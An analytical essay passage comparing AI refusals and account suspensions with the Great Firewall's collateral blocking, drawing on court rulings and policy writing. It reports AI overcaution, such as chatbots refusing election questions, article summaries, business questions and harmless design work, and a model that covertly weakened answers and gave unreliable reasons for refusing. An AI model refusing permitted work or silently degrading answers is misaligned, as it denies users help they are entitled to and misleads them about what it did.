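Some AI measures block people regardless of what they ask. The clearest example is suspending a whole organisation. In April 2026 Anthropic cut off Belo, an Argentine financial technology company, and more than 60 people lost access at once. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) reports that Belo received an email saying it had breached the usage policy, but not which rule it had broken. The only way to appeal was an online form. Access returned after 15 hours, and NDTV quotes Patricio Molina, a Belo executive, as writing, "Apparently, it was a false positive."

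Nobody has published what triggered the suspension. If one employee's chats triggered it, the other employees were in the same position as innocent sites on a blocked address. If Anthropic's system wrongly flagged the whole company, the suspension was an ordinary false positive that affected many people. In either case, most of the work the suspension interrupted had nothing to do with what the system detected.

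Collateral suspensions can happen at Anthropic. Its help page on appeals tells users what to do if their own account is "in good standing" but Anthropic has paused an organisation they belong to because of unusual activity. When customers build their own products on Claude, Anthropic bases warnings on violations across the customer's entire account. A business with thousands of users on one account could presumably receive a warning because of a few of them.

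The same page lists creating an account from an unsupported location as grounds for a ban. This rule doesn't depend on content, and it affects everyone in the location. But if the company means to exclude that location, the ban isn't an error of scope.

Ending a conversation is a smaller form of collateral blocking. When ChatGPT closed a chat because of the name "David Mayer", the user couldn't continue with even unrelated topics in that chat. But the filter had to find the name first, so this was a string-matching rule with an unusually broad effect. The GFW does something similar when it detects a forbidden name and then briefly blocks everything else on the same server.

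Refusing to discuss a whole topic is less like blocking an address than it seems. In March 2024 Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from answering questions about that year's elections, and TechCentral (2024) reports that Gemini told users to try Google Search instead. That July, Gemini also refused questions about the attempted assassination of Donald Trump, saying it couldn't help with "elections and political figures", according to Fox Business' *Google AI chatbot refuses to answer questions about Trump assassination attempt*.

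Gemini still had to identify what each question was about, so its rule was more like the Henan firewall's blocks on whole suffixes such as .com.au, which checked the domain name but matched only its ending. The refusals were collateral blocking if Google only wanted to avoid misleading voters, but they correctly followed a broad policy if it meant to exclude all political figures.

A closer parallel to a shared server can occur inside a single prompt. Anthropic explains that the classifiers on Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a fallback "can be triggered by content you didn't type". A harmless question can therefore fail because the filter has read an offending passage elsewhere in the prompt. Spörer's tests on annual reports showed how this might look in practice, when DeepSeek's models refused business questions about a company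 whose report quoted Xi Jinping. Unlike the owner of a website on a shared server, the user can often remove the offending content by leaving out the file.

### Strings and resemblance

For most AI filtering, the GFW's string and resemblance rules are the better comparison. Word lists can fail in the same way as GFW domain rules that lack a dot, and the same fix works for both.

Of the GFW's methods, its detection of encrypted proxies has the most in common with AI classifiers, including the base-rate problem. Both systems' designers reduced errors by describing what was harmless. The remaining errors tended to affect harmless material that the system didn't recognise, such as short Chinese texts for the GFW and graduate-level chemistry for Anthropic's classifiers.

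Even here the comparison is imperfect. The GFW has to judge an encrypted connection from the outside because it can't read the contents, whereas a classifier has the full text and can judge it better if it learns more chemistry. The argument is strongest for these rules, but blocking by shared address, the most famous kind of collateral blocking, is a poor guide to how a classifier fails.

### How the two systems differ

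| | The GFW | AI filters | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the filter stops | Access to sites that already exist | Text the model has not yet written | Output filters stop answers that are partly or wholly written |
| Who loses | A publisher and its readers | The person asking | People and publications that a model won't discuss |
| What counts as a target | Usually a fixed list of names and addresses | A contested notion of harm | Word lists; the GFW's search for proxies |
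| What the user sees | A failed connection | Usually a refusal or notice | Answers that a model weakens without saying so |
| Does rephrasing help? | No | Sometimes | Suspended accounts |
| Does another provider help? | Rarely, because the GFW covers the whole border | Often | Rules that most providers share |
| Who decides | The state | The provider | Providers that act under state orders or pressure |

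Several of these differences make AI errors less serious for the people they affect. *Silenced by Design* (El Touny, 2026) describes how Microsoft's Copilot refused to summarise a magazine article about Lavender, an Israeli military AI system, and a think tank's report on AI in the Gaza war. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok gave the summaries straight away. In another case, ChatGPT refused a question about an American policy document but answered once the user had rephrased it. A reader in China who can't open a site has no remedy as simple as switching chatbots or rephrasing a question.

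Switching to another provider helps only if it has different rules. *R1dacted* (2025), a study of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, calls a restriction "local" if only the model under study refuses a topic and "global" if the comparison models refuse it too. Switching models gets around a local restriction but not a global one. Many products also run on the same few models, so someone who moves from one company's chatbot to another's may be using the same model and meet the same refusal.

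The losses can also affect people other than the one asking. When Copilot declined to summarise the magazine article, the magazine lost a possible reader, though its site remained available. When ChatGPT couldn't write Brian Hood's name, it also couldn't tell users that the accusation against him was false. These effects are much weaker than those of an address block, which cuts a publisher off from everyone behind the filter.

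The GFW works from a fixed list, so its mistakes can be measured against that list. The choice of what goes on the list is political, but once the list exists, a site is either on it or not. There is no equivalent list for AI refusals, so any measured rate of over-refusal partly reflects disagreement about what a model should refuse.

The difference in visibility is smaller than it first appears. Wendzel and colleagues call censorship overt if it tells the user about the block, for example with a blocking page, and covert if it produces a misleading error. The GFW's methods are mostly covert. Cloudflare notes that after an address block, the user sees only a failed connection, and the site's operators don't learn of the block until people complain, because their server can't detect it.

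An AI refusal is at least visible, but it may not include a reason. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found 144 refusals by GPT-4o that gave no reason, and 72% of these were identical. Newer models give reasons more often, but the reasons may be wrong. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* tested ten models in 2026. Some cited a general policy against criticising named leaders such as Xi Jinping, then wrote the same kind of material about Donald Trump or King Charles. The Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions about social media posts, concluded that a model's explanation of its own refusal is not reliable evidence of why it refused.

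AI filtering can be covert as well, as when Fable 5 weakened some of its answers about AI development without telling users. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic disclosed this in one paragraph of a 319-page system card, and researchers and developers objected within hours. A user who unknowingly gets a weakened answer is arguably worse off than one whose connection fails, who at least knows that something went wrong.

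### Two courts on collateral blocking

Courts in the United States and Europe have both ruled against governments whose orders blocked innocent sites. Neither case involved AI, but the courts' reasoning helps show when over-broad blocking is unlawful and who is responsible for it.

The American case concerned a 2002 Pennsylvania law that required internet providers to disable access to child sexual abuse material. The state's attorney general could have asked a court for blocking orders but sent providers about 500 notices instead. Stanford CIS (2004) describes the notices as pressure to block "voluntarily" without a court proceeding. Most providers complied by blocking addresses or DNS names.

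In *Center for Democracy & Technology v. Pappert* (2004), a federal district court found that the providers had blocked more than 1,190,000 innocent websites to reach fewer than 400 targets, or nearly 3,000 for each one. More than half of the innocent sites were blocked because of just two addresses. The court gave the example of a community centre in rural Pennsylvania, whose site shared its address with at least 15,574 others. Laura Blain, who ran the site, spent days looking for a technical fault before her internet provider discovered the block.

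The attorney general argued that the law did not require overblocking and that the providers had chosen their own methods. The court rejected this argument. More precise filtering by full web address was possible in theory, but it would have cost one provider millions of dollars, and another's network was too fast for the available products. If a law lets companies choose how to comply, and most reasonably choose a method that suppresses lawful speech, the law is responsible for that burden. The state also had no evidence that the blocks had reduced child abuse, and the law's procedures gave publishers no notice or hearing.

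The European case directly challenged a block on a shared address. In December 2012 Russia's drug control agency ordered a block on a site with humorous folk tales about cannabis. Vladimir Kharitonov's site, which carried news about electronic publishing, was hosted on the same American server and also became unreachable in Russia. Kharitonov lost in the Russian courts. The Constitutional Court said the real cause was the hosting company's lack of diligence and that he should take the matter up with the company.

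The European Court of Human Rights disagreed in *Vladimir Kharitonov v. Russia* (2020). Any interference with free expression must have a basis in law, and no law forbade anything on Kharitonov's site. Before blocking an address, the regulator didn't have to check whether other sites shared it, tell their owners or get a court's approval. The court held that a state agency must ensure that a block "strictly targets the illegal content", whatever method it uses. It ruled against Russia even though, as Russia pointed out, private internet providers had put the order into effect.

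Voorhoof's *ECtHR* (2020) summarises this case and three other Russian cases that the court decided the same day. It distinguishes collateral blocking from excessive blocking, in which a whole site is blocked because of one page or file. Many AI errors are closer to excessive blocking. For example, a word list may delete a long answer because of one name, but everything it removes belongs to the same answer. Suspending a whole organisation over one member's chats would be collateral in Voorhoof's sense.

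### Do the rulings reach AI providers?

Neither ruling restricts the filters a private company chooses for itself, such as one that refuses questions about chemistry. The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits what governments can do to speech, and the court in Pennsylvania applied it to a state law. The European court also ruled on interference by a state.

The reasoning does carry over if a state orders an AI company to filter. By the logic of the Pennsylvania ruling, a government couldn't order a company to make its model withhold something illegal and then blame the company for filtering too broadly when no precise filter was practical. The objection that AI filters read content might even make such a law harder to defend in the United States. The Pennsylvania court took seriously the argument for a more lenient test because it saw no evidence that anyone had blocked the innocent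 sites for what they said, though the law failed even that test. A state couldn't make the same argument for a filter that examines the meaning of every answer.

The court also found that a company hosting a website can remove one item without affecting anything else. An AI provider has similar control over its model's answers. It can't claim, as the Pennsylvania internet providers could, that its equipment reads only addresses or names, though it still has to recognise which answers are harmful.

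Some governments already compel AI companies to filter outputs. China's standards specify which questions models must refuse, though they also limit wrongful refusals. In the United States, pressure is more common than direct orders. Anthropic may have been responding to such pressure when it added a stricter cybersecurity classifier to Fable 5 after the export controls of June 2026. The public record doesn't show whether officials asked for that classifier, so it is hard to say how far the government was responsible for the extra over-broad filtering.

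Companies may also filter too broadly because they fear being sued. El Touny argues that refusing a controversial question is easier for them than risking damages or a scandal. Legal scholars call this kind of private suppression "collateral censorship", and *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) cites a 2011 article on it by Felix Wu. Despite the similar name, it differs from collateral blocking because it concerns why a company suppresses speech, and the suppression itself may be precise. But fear of liability gives a company a reason to prefer wrong blocks to missed targets, which is the premise the original argument lacked.

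Human rights standards go further than the two rulings. A 2016 Council of Europe recommendation, which the Kharitonov judgment quotes, covers blocking and filtering by "private-sector actors" as well as states, but it is addressed to governments and is not binding. The Oversight Board relies on United Nations principles under which all companies have a responsibility to respect human rights. These principles provide a standard for criticising an AI company, but they don't give a user grounds to sue over a wrongful refusal.

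### Writers for and against the comparison

Most writers who compare AI refusals with censorship are concerned about power over information. El Touny's best argument is that refusals can keep people from public knowledge without them knowing who made the decision or why. Copilot's output mentioned "blocked content" but initially didn't identify who had blocked it. A student or journalist whose organisation allows only Copilot would have no alternative. The evidence is a handful of cases, so it shows that such refusals happen but not how often.

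The Oversight Board has better evidence of a pattern. It asked models for flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders around the world. The models refused 34% of requests about places that restrict political speech and 14% of those about places that don't, even though the requests came from an Australian address. The Board warns of "censorship-by-proxy", in which one country's speech laws affect users everywhere. That would be comparable to the GFW's forged DNS answers reaching users abroad. But the Board says it can't tell whether training data, deliberate restrictions or something else caused the difference, and it used only a few prompts.

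Others apply free-speech standards to the companies' rules. The Future of Free Speech's *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI* (2024) judged providers' content policies too vague and broad to meet the human rights tests of legality and necessity. Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt, who write for the same organisation, accept that the law may not require AI companies to protect expression, but argue that the companies' influence should oblige them to. A 2024 essay in Time gives the example of Lenny Bruce, an American comedian who was convicted of obscenity and later pardoned. Chatbots praised Bruce for challenging the limits of free speech but, according to the essay, treated his material as harmful.

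Some researchers build the comparison into their definitions. Noels and colleagues call any explicit refusal to discuss a political figure "hard censorship" and the omission of important facts "soft censorship". These definitions make measurement easier because researchers don't need to know the motive, but a refusal counted as hard censorship could be political, cautious or a mistake.

Outright rejections of the comparison are harder to find. The closest is *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025), which treats censorship as the kind of refusal that suppresses politically sensitive content, often under outside pressure. Other refusals come from safety rules or a lack of knowledge. On this view, a model that won't explain how to stop a Python process has made a mistake, and calling the refusal censorship would hide the difference between a clumsy safety measure and a political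 one. This is a good reason to use the word carefully, but it doesn't affect a comparison limited to errors of scope, since the GFW's block on a chess club's website wasn't political either.

American free-speech advocates also have a practical reason to distinguish AI filtering from state censorship. FIRE, a group that campaigns for free expression, considers government pressure on AI companies the main danger and wants officials to disclose what they ask companies to change. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* describes how Missouri's attorney general called it "censorship" when chatbots ranked Trump low among presidents, and pressed the AI companies over the rankings. If any unwelcome answer counts as censorship, officials can use the word to justify interfering with chatbots' answers. Platformer argues that the First Amendment protects such answers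 from the government.

It is unclear how much governments already shape chatbots' answers. PBS reports that university researchers found no evidence of deliberate attempts to influence chatbots' output, though they expect governments to try. The researchers must not have been counting the requirements China openly imposes on its own AI services.

Techdirt's *Creativity, Freedom Of Speech & Freedom Of Thought* argues for fewer restrictions on private chats with AI than on social media posts, because a chatbot's answer goes to one person, who may never show it to anyone. This difference makes AI filtering harder to justify than blocking websites, which are open to the public. The argument is persuasive for offensive jokes but much weaker for instructions that one person could use to hurt many others.

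No published work seems to have compared AI refusals with the blocking of a shared IP address. The nearest is an opinion column in The Blaze, which says that Claude refused to help improve the design of a website belonging to Heartland, an American think tank. The column likens this to a power company cutting off a newspaper it dislikes. If the column is accurate, Claude refused harmless design work because of whose website it was, which somewhat resembles an address block. But Claude had apparently considered what Heartland would use the website for, whereas a router enforcing an address block drops packets without identifying the site they came from.
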